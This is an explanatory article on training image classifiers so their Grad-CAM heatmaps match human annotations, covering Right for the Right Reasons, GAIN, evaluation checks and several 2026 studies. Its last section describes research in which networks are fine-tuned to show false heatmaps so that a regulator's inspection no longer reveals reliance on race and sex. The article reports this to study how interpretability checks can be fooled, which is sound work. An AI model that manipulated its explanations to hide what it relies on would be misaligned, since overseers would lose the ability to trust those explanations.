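# Training vision models so their heatmaps match human-annotated evidence

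## What a heatmap loss is and what it is meant to change

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label to a picture. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters until its labels match the correct ones, but does not constrain which parts of the picture it uses. If nearly every training photograph of a boat also contains water, a network can do well by detecting water. A shortcut is a feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2023) gives two real examples: a model that separated huskies from wolves almost perfectly by the background, and pneumonia detectors that relied heavily on artefacts in chest radiographs.

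A heatmap scores every location in a picture by how much it supposedly contributed to a prediction. Researchers have long used heatmaps to catch shortcuts in finished models. A heatmap loss uses them during training, as an extra term in the training objective that penalises disagreement between the network's heatmap and a human annotation. The annotation marks the relevant evidence with a mask, a box, a drawing or a record of the person's gaze. The loss is meant to make the network base its predictions on the marked region, but training may correct the heatmap while the predictions are still based on the shortcut.

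The approach goes by names such as explanation-guided learning and explanatory supervision. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) applies it to medical scans, using a separate expert annotation for each disease. *Learning to Look* (2025) replaces the human annotator with a vision-language model that produces the target map from a text prompt.

### From feature channels to a Grad-CAM map

A convolutional network turns a picture into a stack of grids called feature channels, each with high values where a particular learned pattern appears. In late layers the grids are coarse (14 by 14 cells in VGG, a standard network of the 2010s), and each cell depends on a wide patch of pixels. The remaining layers convert the stack into one number per class, the class score. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of a score with respect to a cell is the rate at which the score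 changes when that cell's value changes slightly.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine these ingredients into a heatmap. Write $f_k$ for channel $k$, $s$ for the score of the class in question before softmax, and $Z$ for the number of cells. Then

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial f_k(i,j)}, \qquad A = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k f_k\Big).$$

The weight $w_k$ is the average gradient over the channel, a rough measure of how much the class score depends on that pattern. The map $A$ is the weighted sum of the channels after ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues used ReLU because they wanted only evidence in favour of the class. They also found that it helps the map locate objects. Without it, the error of bounding boxes drawn from the map on ImageNet, a large photo collection, rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.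 ReLU is therefore useful for making a map that matches human boxes, but it hides evidence against the class, which can decide a prediction just as well.

A special case that matters later is a network that averages each channel over its cells and takes a weighted sum of the averages. Each channel's gradient is then the same in every cell, and $w_k$ equals the classifier's weight for channel $k$ up to a constant factor, which rescaling the map removes.

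This kind of heatmap is different from input gradients and attention weights. The input gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel (or each region feature, in models that take those as input), and it measures local sensitivity. Attention weights are numbers that some networks compute to pool their own features. Papers often call both attention weights and Grad-CAM maps "attention maps", which causes confusion.

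### The extra term

In its general form the training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D(A, H),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, $H$ is the annotation at the resolution of the map, $D$ is some distance between the two, and $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, use the same objective with a slot for the heatmap method, so that an input gradient can take the place of a Grad-CAM map. The annotation does not cover anything up. The network still receives the whole picture during training, shortcut included, and at test time it receives the picture and no annotation.

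The choice of $D$ affects what the network is penalised for. *Tell Me Where to Look* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses the squared difference between the Grad-CAM map and the mask, which reaches zero only when the map fills the marked region. The loss had two intended uses. One was segmentation, where the map itself is the output and an ordinary classifier's map is inadequate because it covers only the most distinctive part of an object. The other was to stop a network from recognising boats by the water around them. Segmentation requires the map to fill the region, but the boat problem does not. A network that recognises a boat by its mast has taken no shortcut, yet this loss still penalises it for every part of the hull that the map leaves dark.

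Other losses penalise only the evidence outside the mask. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tests GradMask, among other methods. GradMask takes the difference between two class scores and penalises its input gradient outside the mask. Such a loss lets the network use any part of the object. But a blank map satisfies the loss perfectly, so training relies on the task loss alone to keep some evidence inside the mask.

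Researchers can also use the same annotation without optimising any map. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) gives networks the same bounding box as an input mask, as a guide for an attention branch or as a signal that routes evidence, and the resulting Grad-CAM maps differ widely.

### Right for the Right Reasons

The line of work goes back to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Quintin, who surveyed the area in a roundup for the Alignment Forum, knows of no earlier paper that improves a model's training with human annotations of this kind, although Ross and colleagues themselves cite older work on "annotator rationales" for support vector machines and text classifiers. Their loss has three terms:

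$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(M_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

Here $n$ runs over images, $d$ over pixels and $k$ over classes; $y$ is the correct label, $\hat y$ the predicted probability and $\theta$ the network's parameters. The mask $M$ is 1 for pixels a person has marked as irrelevant. The first term rewards correct predictions, the second penalises sensitivity to irrelevant pixels, and the third is an ordinary penalty on large parameters.

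Ross and colleagues give two reasons for shrinking the irrelevant gradients instead of enlarging the relevant ones. The gradient should be small far from the boundary between classes, even at relevant pixels, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be elsewhere. They use gradients of log probabilities because these performed best in practice. Gradients of the probabilities themselves are steepest near the class boundary, so penalizing them would have little effect where the network is confident.

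Their main image test was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. In the training set the shade of the square encodes the digit, and in the test set it is random. Their small network reached 96% test accuracy on plain digits. With the decoy, it reached 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. Penalising the gradients in the squares returned test accuracy to the level of plain digits. In a second experiment, on tables of numbers, they joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours so that either set could predict the label. Deleting the flower columns at test time cut average accuracy from 92% to 81%. After training with the penalty on those columns, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

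So in these cases the training did change what the model used, but the conditions were favorable. The networks had two small hidden layers and no convolutions, the penalty acted directly on the inputs, and the masks covered the shortcut exactly.

Held-out accuracy is a poor guide for choosing $\lambda_1$, because held-out data usually contain the same shortcut and so favour a model that exploits it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size, and report that values ten times larger or smaller do little harm. At much larger values, their model did no better than guessing. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) describes a related failure in a toy problem with two inputs. When the gradient penalty is much larger than the task loss, training concentrates on setting the gradient to zero where it can,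 usually at the edge of the data.

The case for heatmap losses depends on a condition that Ross and colleagues state openly. If explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining them to match what experts know should change the behaviour in the same direction. But the explanations must still be faithful after this training. A heatmap method may describe ordinary networks quite well and still misdescribe a network trained towards a particular heatmap.

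### Differentiating a gradient

Gradient descent differentiates the loss with respect to the parameters, so if the loss already contains a derivative, training requires second derivatives. For example, suppose a network has one pixel $x$ and score $s = v\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(ux)$, with $ux$ positive. The input gradient is $uv$, so the penalty on it is $(uv)^2$. Updating $u$ requires the derivative of the penalty with respect to $u$, which is $2uv\cdot v$. The last factor, $v$, is the second derivative of the score, taken once with respect to $x$ and once with respect to $u$.

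In a full-sized network, the software runs forward to compute the score, backward to the pixels to get the gradient, and then backward again through both passes. This is called double backpropagation. Drucker and Le Cun used it in 1992 to penalise the input gradient everywhere, without annotations, and found that this alone can improve generalisation. In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) derives the rules for a wide range of networks and points out that ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so the input gradient, and any penalty on it, jumps from one piece to the next. According to Etmann's analysis, averaging over batches of images keeps this from being much of a problem in practice.

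The penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* noticeably slows training and increases memory use. Zhang and colleagues timed ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, at 38.5 training steps per second without it and 12.5 with it. For VGG-16, the speed fell from 12.1 to 2.6 steps per second and memory use rose from 4.4 to 9.7 gigabytes. Their alternative penalises the activations in the marked area, which the forward pass computes anyway, and ran at 36.7 steps per second on ResNet-18.

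A Grad-CAM loss requires differentiating twice only through the layers above the feature channels. If those layers simply average each channel and take a weighted sum of the averages, the channel weight $w_k$ is a parameter times a constant, so ordinary backpropagation is enough.

### Use, plausibility and faithfulness

A model uses a region if changing the region's content changes the prediction. For planted shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues give a strict version of this definition that involves only inputs and outputs, not heatmaps. A classifier does not rely on the planted signal if shuffling the signals among the labels leaves its output unchanged.

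Plausibility and faithfulness are separate properties of a heatmap. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. A heatmap is plausible to the extent that it agrees with what people marked. A standard measure of this is intersection over union (IoU), the area where two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. A map that highlights the water behind a boat is implausible, but it is faithful if the network identifies boats by detecting water. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a text generator that learns from human explanations to explain another model's decisions. Its explanations will sound right, but they need not reflect how that model decides. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst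 case, for instance when a judge takes it for the model's reasoning.

One of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules is that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgements or human labels, because these carry people's ideas of what the model ought to do. A higher IoU after training with a heatmap loss is therefore evidence only of plausibility, and it is expected anyway because the loss optimises agreement with the annotations. *Learning from the Right Regions* acknowledges that its better localisation means better alignment with the annotations and is not direct evidence of causal faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation simplifies and a counterexample nearly always exists. For a heatmap loss, what matters is how faithful the map remains under training.

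### Four checks

Four checks help to tell a changed model from a changed map.

**A shifted test** measures accuracy on pictures in which the shortcut is absent or reversed. Decoy MNIST randomises the shortcut in its test pictures. Viviano and colleagues built a harsher test, in which a small box in one bottom corner appears with one class in training and the opposite class in testing. A model that relies on the box therefore gets every test picture wrong. Shifted tests are limited because accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to the marked region.

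**Removing regions** comes closest to the definition of use. The experimenter blanks, blurs or replaces part of the picture and records how the prediction changes. This tests use if the removed region is one that a person marked, and faithfulness if it is one that the heatmap highlights. Dembinsky and colleagues compare a model's accuracy on pictures that contain only the object with its accuracy on pictures that contain only the shortcut, and take the difference as a measure of preference for the object. A picture with a hole in it resembles nothing in the training data, so the model may react to the hole itself. Viviano and colleagues therefore shuffle the pixels outside the mask when they mask pictures for training, which destroys the spatial content without adding a consistent artefact.

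**A scrambled-annotation control** repeats the training with the same loss but random or wrong annotations. It is needed because Drucker and Le Cun found that penalising the gradient everywhere can improve generalisation. Penalising it in random places might do the same, in which case the improvement would not come from what the human annotators marked. Quintin gives this smoothing effect as the likely reason why random annotations have worked about as well as human ones in some question-answering models.

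**A second attribution method** is a heatmap method not used in training. If only the optimised map moves onto the object, the training probably changed little else. The second method has to work differently from the first. Dembinsky and colleagues trained on input gradients and then evaluated six methods. The gains carried over to two close relatives, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but much more weakly to occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which alter the image and observe the output. Quintin proposes a stricter test of a heatmap method, which is to annotate every feature that could solve the task, penalise the model when its heatmap highlights any of them, and measure the remaining accuracy. Any accuracy that remains once the map is blank comes from evidence the method cannot detect.

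Dembinsky and colleagues applied three of these checks in one benchmark and left training on deliberately uninformative annotations to future work. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut to the label, which was a coloured corner patch, the type of background or an overall colour cast. Heatmap losses raised the share of the heatmap inside the object by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy with the shortcut randomised rose by at most 1.6 points on average, and that figure is optimistic because they chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the same test. Training on pictures of the object alone, with no heatmap loss, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The pictures are artificial, and the loss used an input gradient as the heatmap rather than a Grad-CAM map. In one setting, where the corner patch matched the label 95% of the time, a combination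 of losses improved accuracy, reliance on the object and plausibility, but made the heatmaps less faithful. They interpret this as the heatmap shifting towards the object more than the model's reliance on the object did.

### A network with four cells

A toy network small enough to work through by hand makes it easier to see how a map could outrun the model that produces it. Divide a picture into four cells, with the object at the top left and the shortcut at the bottom right. The last convolutional layer has a single active channel,

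$$f = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and the classifier averages it over the four cells and multiplies by a weight of 1. The class score is $(0+0+0+2)/4 = 0.5$, and all of it comes from the shortcut.

Raising any cell by one unit raises the score by a quarter, so the Grad-CAM weight is $1/4$ and the map holds 0.5 at the bottom right and zero elsewhere. Scaled to its maximum, and next to the annotator's mask, it is

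$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The map misses the object and lights up the shortcut, so the summed squared error is $1 + 1 = 2$.

Adjusting the classifier's weight does little to reduce that error, because any positive weight gives the same rescaled map. A negative weight blanks the map and cuts the error to 1, but it also makes the score negative, which raises the task loss. Changing the filters below the channel can reduce the error further. If they come to respond to both the object and the shortcut, with a 2 in both cells, the error is 1 and the score doubles to 1. If they come to respond only to the object, as the annotator wanted, the 2 is at the top left, the error is 0 and the score is still 0.5. But the error depends only on the map, so a network can also bring it to zero, or very near, while its score still depends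 on the shortcut. Blanking the bottom right of the picture would reveal this, because the score would change.

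## Boats without water: supervising Grad-CAM with object masks

Li and colleagues introduced the Guided Attention Inference Network (GAIN) in 2018. During training, GAIN erases the image regions that the Grad-CAM map highlights and penalises the network if it still recognises the object in what remains. An extended version adds the squared difference between the map and a human-annotated mask to the loss. Li and colleagues also tested their networks under distribution shift, using real photographs of boats out of water and of water without boats.

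### Erasing what the map highlights

GAIN runs one network twice on every training image. In the first run, the network classifies the image, and GAIN computes a Grad-CAM map $A^c$ for each class $c$ present in it. The gradients in this step supply the map's channel weights and do not update any parameters. But the map stays in the computation graph, so a later loss on the map can change the network.

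The next step turns the map into a soft mask $T$ and removes the masked part from the picture $I$:

$$T(A^c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(A^c-\sigma)}},\qquad I^{*c}=I-T(A^c)\odot I .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a threshold, $k$ sets how sharp the cut is, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where the map is well above the threshold, $T$ is close to 1 and the pixel drops to nearly zero, while pixels where the map is well below it stay almost unchanged. A hard cut-off would erase the same pixels, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it would give the map no training signal.

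In the second run the same network classifies the erased picture. The attention mining loss is the average score that each class still gets after its own evidence has gone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{am}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_c s^c(I^{*c}),$$

where $n$ is the number of classes in the picture. Li and colleagues add this to the classification loss with a weight of 1 and call the result self-guidance, because it needs no annotation beyond the class labels.

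The loss is meant to make maps more complete. If the map covers only a boat's mast, the hull remains after the erasing and the boat score stays high. Extending the map over the hull lowers the score. A map that covered the whole picture would also lower it, because everything would be erased. In the longer journal version, *Guided Attention Inference Network* (2019), Li, Wu and colleagues state that optimising both losses together prevents this, and they report no trouble with convergence.

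Self-guidance does not favour the object over a shortcut. The four-cell network, for example, responds only to the shortcut at the bottom right, and its map highlights that cell. Erasing the cell leaves the object, to which the network does not respond, so the score is zero and the attention mining loss is already at its minimum.

Now suppose the network responds weakly to the object, with 0.5 at the top left, as well as to the shortcut, with 2 at the bottom right. The rescaled map holds 0.25 and 1, and a threshold of 0.5 erases only the shortcut. The score on the remaining picture is $0.5/4 = 0.125$. Training can remove this penalty without making the network stop using the shortcut, either by strengthening the response to the object until the map covers the object or by eliminating that response. The classification loss favours strengthening it, since that raises the score on the intact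 picture.

### Adding the masks

The extended version, which Li and colleagues call GAIN-ext, adds a term for the training pictures that have a human mask $H^c$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{am}}+10\,\mathcal{L}_{e},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{e}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_c (A^c-H^c)^2 .$$

The mask term has a weight of 10 but does not necessarily dominate, because the terms are on different scales (a class score and a squared difference between maps) and masks made up only 1% to 10% of the labels in training.

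The two added terms do more together than either does alone. With only the mask term, the score can still depend on the shortcut, as in the four-cell network. But when the map is on the boat, the erasing step removes the boat and leaves the water, and the attention mining loss penalises any boat score that the water still produces. In effect, the network trains on pictures of water without boats, which the original data lack. Because this penalty acts on the network's output, GAIN-ext is a stronger method than a heatmap loss by itself, but its results are also harder to attribute to the heatmap loss.

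### Segmentation

Most of the paper's experiments test segmentation on PASCAL VOC 2012, a benchmark of photographs with 20 object classes plus background. The training set has 10,582 pictures with class labels, and the validation set has 1,449. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes.

Li and colleagues kept every pixel whose map value exceeded 20% of the maximum and passed these regions as seeds to SEC, an existing method that trains a separate segmentation network. SEC scored 50.7 with its original seeds and 55.3 with seeds from the self-guided network, just above the 55.0 of the best earlier method in their comparison that used only class labels. Training the map-producing network with 200 masks raised the score by another 3.0 points, to 58.3. Increasing the number of masks to 1,464 added only 2.2 more, for a score of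 60.5. SEC's own training used no masks in any of these runs, so the gains came from better maps.

Newer methods have surpassed these scores. On the same validation set, *DiCLIP* (2026) reports 78.8 from class labels, using large pretrained models, and *CRF Loss is How Networks Should Learn Boundaries in Weakly Supervised Segmentation* (2026) reports 81.1 with extra averaging at test time.

For the question of use, segmentation scores carry little weight in any case, because they measure plausibility.

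### Boats and water

The plain classifier trained on VOC tended to highlight sea and water when it predicted a boat. To test whether it relied on them, Li and colleagues collected 50 internet pictures of boats without water and 50 of water without boats. They tested the networks they had trained for segmentation, with the same loss weights, which lowers the risk that they tuned the method to this test.

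| Accuracy on | Plain classifier | Self-guidance | 9 boat masks | 23 boat masks | 78 boat masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC validation set | 83% | 90% | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| Boats without water | 42% | 48% | 64% | 74% | 84% |
| Water without boats | 30% | 62% | 68% | 76% | 84% |
| Both shifted sets | 36% | 55% | 66% | 75% | 84% |

The boat mask counts understate how much annotation the networks received. They include only the boat masks among 200, 400 and 1,464 masks chosen at random from all classes, so the network with "9 boat masks" also had 191 masks of other things.

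The plain classifier did worse than chance. It predicted a boat in 70% of the pictures that had only water and in 42% of those that had a boat. One would expect this from a network that detects water, so the result confirms what the heatmap suggested.

Overall accuracy alone could mislead here, because a network that never predicted a boat would score 50%. From the plain classifier to the network trained with 78 boat masks, correct detections rose from 42% to 84%, while false alarms on water fell from 70% to 16%. Simply predicting boats less often would have reduced correct detections too, so it cannot explain the improvement.

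Self-guidance raised accuracy on water without boats by 32 points, but accuracy on boats without water by only 6, or three pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that the network learned to rely on the boat and the water together, so that water alone was no longer enough, but that it could not separate the two without supervision showing which was which. The erasing step offers a more direct explanation, which is compatible with theirs. Whenever the map covered the boat but missed some of the water, erasing the highlighted area left a picture of water, and the loss pushed its boat score down. Self-guidance does not supply the opposite case, a boat on dry land.

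Both scenarios improved with masks, which is evidence that the network changed what it relies on. The rise from 36% to 84% is far too large to be chance in a sample of 100 pictures. The smaller steps are less certain. Going from self-guidance to 9 boat masks changed the result on a net 11 pictures, about 1.6 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent, and Li and colleagues report only one figure per network, with no spread over repeated training runs. Accuracy on the ordinary validation set also rose, so part of the gain may reflect a generally better classifier, though from self-guidance onwards it rose only 4 points, compared with 29 on the shifted pictures.

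The boat experiment does not show how much of this the mask term achieved on its own. The self-guided and mask-trained networks differ only in the masks, but the masks also affect the erasing step. They change the heatmap, which determines what the erasing step removes, and the attention mining loss then acts on the network's output for the altered picture. Some of the gain above 55% may therefore have come through erasing. Separating the two effects would require a network trained with the mask term but without erasing, which the experiment did not include. It also had no control with scrambled annotations, so it cannot show that the gain depends on masks that outline the right objects, although the steady improvement with more masks makes that likely.

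### A camera and a workpiece

An experiment on an industrial camera comes closer to isolating the effect of the heatmap term. The task was to tell apart two orientations of the camera, which is so symmetric that only gaps and small markers on its surface distinguish them. Li and colleagues trained on 700 pictures and drew boxes around the critical areas in 40 of them, a little over 5%. They used two test sets of 100 pictures each, one with the same background and viewpoint as the training set and one with a different background and viewpoint.

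The plain VGG classifier was right on nearly all of the first set and on about half of the second, which is chance level for two classes. Trained with the boxes, the network classified every picture in both sets correctly. According to the journal version, this network had only a classification stream and a stream for the annotated pictures, with the boxes converted to masks. If so, the erasing loss was not used, and a squared error on the maps of 40 pictures raised accuracy on the second set from chance to 100%.

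That is the best evidence in either paper that a Grad-CAM loss alone can change what a network uses. It is still a toy experiment, as Li and colleagues call it in their figures, with one object and 100 shifted pictures. Boxes in random places would have been an easy control, because drawing them takes no skill. Without that control, we can't rule out that the extra loss worked partly by disturbing the network's reliance on the training background, whatever the boxes contained.

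Li and colleagues added a larger test in the journal version. They trained a network on 6,118 pictures from an office to classify a workpiece into four orientations, then tested it on 2,059 pictures taken inside a factory machine. A plain DenseNet, a convolutional network newer than VGG, reached 42.30% accuracy. With 60 boxes, accuracy rose to 58.96%, and with 120 it rose to 73.00%. The box loss in this test pushes the map to zero outside the box and, inside it, towards the output of a separate program that finds foreground objects.

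The test set is large enough to make chance an implausible explanation, and doubling the boxes added 14 points. But this version of the method also restores the erasing loss, and there is no result for self-guidance without boxes. Li and colleagues observe that boxes moved the map onto the workpiece whether or not the prediction was correct. In their examples with 60 boxes, the map was on the workpiece, but the network still classified the 180-degree and 270-degree positions as 90 degrees.

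Other researchers have since used GAIN as a comparison method in work on background bias. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses it for COVID-19 detection and dog breed classification. The paper treats the mask loss as the part of GAIN that matters for reducing background bias, and applies that loss to every training image.

### Mask losses without erasing

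Two studies from 2026 drop the erasing step and supervise maps on newer networks. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) subtract the average Grad-CAM value inside the mask from the average outside it and add the difference to the training loss. They trained six networks, including three with transformer layers, on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. They compared their loss with ordinary training and with supervision from regions produced by CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

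The maps were much better with mask supervision. For ResNet-18 on pets, their IoU with the true mask was 67.1%, compared with 2.5% when CLIP regions were used for supervision. Hundal and colleagues then set pixels to zero in the order each network's map ranked them. Confidence fell faster in the mask-trained networks, with an area under the curve 39% lower than for CLIP supervision. When they restored pixels to a blank image in the same order, the area was 35.3% higher for the mask-trained networks. They report similar trends when comparing mask supervision with ordinary training.

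This is good evidence that the mask-trained maps highlighted pixels that mattered to the prediction, but it does not establish that training changed which pixels mattered. The test removed pixels in the order set by each network's own map, so a network that had relied on the animal all along would also do better once its map covered the animal. Testing whether training changed what the network relied on would require blanking the same regions for both networks, the animal in one run and the background in another, and comparing the drops.

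Adding a map loss often raised accuracy on ordinary test pictures, for instance from 73.9% to 78.2% for ResNet-18 on pets. But training with the true masks gave higher accuracy than training with the CLIP regions in only half of the 18 combinations of network and dataset. On pets, the true masks did better for ResNet-18 (77.8% against 73.1%) but worse for the transformer Swin (90.6% against 91.5%). Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit may be better maps, with smaller gains in accuracy. Because the CLIP regions are not random, this comparison is not a scrambled-annotation control. The study also includes no shifted pictures on which a shortcut would fail.

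The second study, *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026), concerns defects in glass bottles. Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues used the bottle pictures from MVTec-AD, an industrial inspection benchmark, with 209 intact bottles for training and 63 defective ones. Each defective bottle has a mask that is normally used only for evaluation. They trained four convolutional networks with and without the mask loss, and with and without 60 additional synthetic pictures of defects, which have no masks. They used five random seeds for each condition. They also trained a transformer five times without the mask loss, for a total of 85 models.

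The map is simpler than a Grad-CAM map. It averages all channels of the last convolutional layer, sets negative values to zero and rescales the result, so it uses no gradients and does not depend on a class. For defective bottles, the loss combines the squared error between map and mask with a term for the angle between them (cosine similarity). For intact bottles, it penalises any activation in the map. The loss starts after five epochs, when the full network begins to train, and reaches its full weight of 0.5 three epochs later.

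Pixel AUROC measures localisation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defect pixel has a higher map value than a randomly chosen non-defect pixel, and chance level is 0.5. The table gives averages over five seeds on defective bottles held out from training. "Supervised map" is the channel average that the loss optimised, and Grad-CAM is a second attribution method.

| Network | Synthetic pictures | Supervised map, without → with mask loss | Grad-CAM, without → with mask loss |
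|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | no | 0.552 → 0.582 | 0.749 → 0.753 |
| EfficientNetB0 | yes | 0.531 → 0.627 | 0.752 → 0.772 |
| MobileNetV2 | no | 0.563 → 0.585 | 0.623 → 0.623 |
| MobileNetV2 | yes | 0.562 → 0.588 | 0.696 → 0.703 |
| ResNet50 | no | 0.464 → 0.550 | 0.543 → 0.579 |
| ResNet50 | yes | 0.454 → 0.509 | 0.485 → 0.537 |
| ConvNeXt-T | no | 0.680 → 0.645 | 0.877 → 0.877 |
| ConvNeXt-T | yes | 0.629 → 0.503 | 0.680 → 0.661 |

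The supervised map improved significantly in four of the eight settings, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The headline gains of 18.0% for EfficientNetB0 and 18.7% for ResNet50 are relative to low baselines, and ResNet50's was below chance. PatchCore, which learns only from intact bottles and flags deviations from them, scored 0.983. The Grad-CAM maps improved significantly only for ResNet50. Each run held out only 9 to 12 real defects for this comparison, and the synthetic image generator had trained on all the defects, including the held-out ones.

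The loss had no effect on ConvNeXt-T, although its Grad-CAM maps on real data were the best of the four networks. Boroujeni and colleagues suspect the cause is the layer they supervised. In the other three networks the last convolution mixes the channels, while in ConvNeXt-T it filters each channel separately, so the average over channels is nearly flat. They did not check the gradients to confirm this.

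None of these measurements tests which parts of a picture the networks use to classify it. The study has no pictures in which a shortcut is absent or reversed, and it did not blank out the defect or the glass around it to see whether the mask-trained networks reacted differently from the others. Classification did not change significantly for any network. The networks may therefore still use the same cues, but this result doesn't prove it, since a network can switch from one good cue to another without losing or gaining accuracy on familiar pictures. Maps that move closer to the defects also don't guarantee good detection. Both maps of ResNet50 with synthetic pictures moved significantly towards the defects, yet with the mask loss it detected only about one in eight defective bottles.

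## Networks trained to display a false heatmap

The squared-error loss that trains a model's Grad-CAM map to highlight a boat can just as easily train it to highlight the image's border, where there is nothing to recognise. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) did this deliberately in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. They considered a developer who finds that an income predictor relies on race and sex and, instead of fixing it, retrains it so that a regulator's heatmap no longer shows the problem. The procedure is nearly the same as training with a heatmap loss. If accuracy holds while the map moves to an uninformative region, then a map can move without the model changing what it uses.

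### A penalty with a useless target

Heo and colleagues fine-tuned VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, all pretrained on ImageNet, on the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on the heatmap. They used two kinds of map in the penalty, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the class score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn.

In what they call passive fooling, the map becomes uninformative. Write $A$ for the current map of a picture, $A_0$ for the map of the original network and $d$ for the number of cells. The three passive penalties, for one picture, are

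$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert A-m\rVert_2^2,\qquad \sum_{j\in P_k}|A_j|,\qquad -\lVert C(A)-C(A_0)\rVert_1 .$$

The first, Location fooling, pulls every map towards a fixed target $m$, here a frame around the edge of the picture. Apart from the target, its loss is the squared error that Li and colleagues used with their object masks. Top-k fooling suppresses the cells $P_k$ that scored highest in the original map. Center-mass fooling moves the map's centre of mass $C$ as far as possible from its original position.

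Active fooling makes the map point at the wrong object. Heo and colleagues assembled pictures containing both an African elephant and a fire engine, and trained each class's map towards the original map of the other:

$$\frac{1}{2d}\Big(\lVert A^{c_1}-A_0^{c_2}\rVert_2^2+\lVert A^{c_2}-A_0^{c_1}\rVert_2^2\Big).$$

They computed this penalty on 1,100 of the assembled pictures and the classification loss on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which was the key to maintaining accuracy.

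Heo and colleagues scored the result by counting the pictures on which the penalty, or a related measure, met a threshold. For Location fooling, the squared error had to be 0.2 or less (a blank map would score about 0.49). For Center-mass fooling, the heatmap's centre had to move by at least a tenth of the picture's diagonal. They set the thresholds by looking at example maps, so the exact percentages are somewhat arbitrary.

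The table gives success rates on 10,000 validation pictures. Each cell lists the rate for Grad-CAM, then LRP, then a plain gradient, all computed at a late layer.

| Penalty | Network | Grad-CAM in the loss | LRP in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | VGG19 | 89.2 / 5.8 / 0.0 | 0.8 / 87.5 / 66.8 |
| Location | ResNet50 | 97.3 / 0.8 / 0.0 | 42.1 / 83.2 / 81.1 |
| Location | DenseNet121 | 81.8 / 0.4 / 92.1 | 35.7 / 26.6 / 88.2 |
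| Top-k | VGG19 | 96.0 / 30.9 / 0.1 | 31.5 / 96.3 / 9.8 |
| Top-k | ResNet50 | 99.9 / 5.3 / 0.3 | 46.3 / 61.5 / 19.3 |
| Top-k | DenseNet121 | 98.3 / 1.9 / 3.7 | 62.3 / 53.8 / 66.7 |
| Center-mass | VGG19 | 81.0 / 66.3 / 0.1 | 49.9 / 99.9 / 15.4 |
| Center-mass | ResNet50 | 67.3 / 0.8 / 0.2 | 66.4 / 63.3 / 50.3 |
| Center-mass | DenseNet121 | 72.7 / 21.8 / 29.2 | 66.8 / 51.9 / 28.8 |

Grad-CAM heatmaps were easy to change. Every penalty on them succeeded on at least two thirds of the pictures, none of which the networks had seen during fine-tuning.

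Active fooling was less reliable. Training with LRP in the loss swapped VGG19's two LRP maps on about 95% of 200 held-out pictures, and its Grad-CAM maps on 96.5%. Training with Grad-CAM in the loss swapped ResNet50's maps 76% of the time for one class and 87.5% for the other. For VGG19, the rates were only 1% for the elephant and 70% for the fire engine. On DenseNet121, active fooling almost never passed the threshold.

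Fine-tuning reduced accuracy only slightly. The original networks classified 72.4%, 76.1% and 74.4% of the ImageNet validation set correctly. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points across all 24 fine-tuned versions, so a user comparing accuracies would probably not notice the change.

After training on Grad-CAM, checking the map with a second attribution method would usually have revealed a problem, because the other two maps mostly failed to reach the false target. But on DenseNet121, the plain gradient map reached the border on 92.1% of pictures, more often than the Grad-CAM map did. Transfer from LRP to the other methods was generally stronger than from Grad-CAM, and Heo and colleagues had no explanation for the difference. A low rate in the table shows only that the second map missed the false target, not that it was correct.

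### What the fooled network still used

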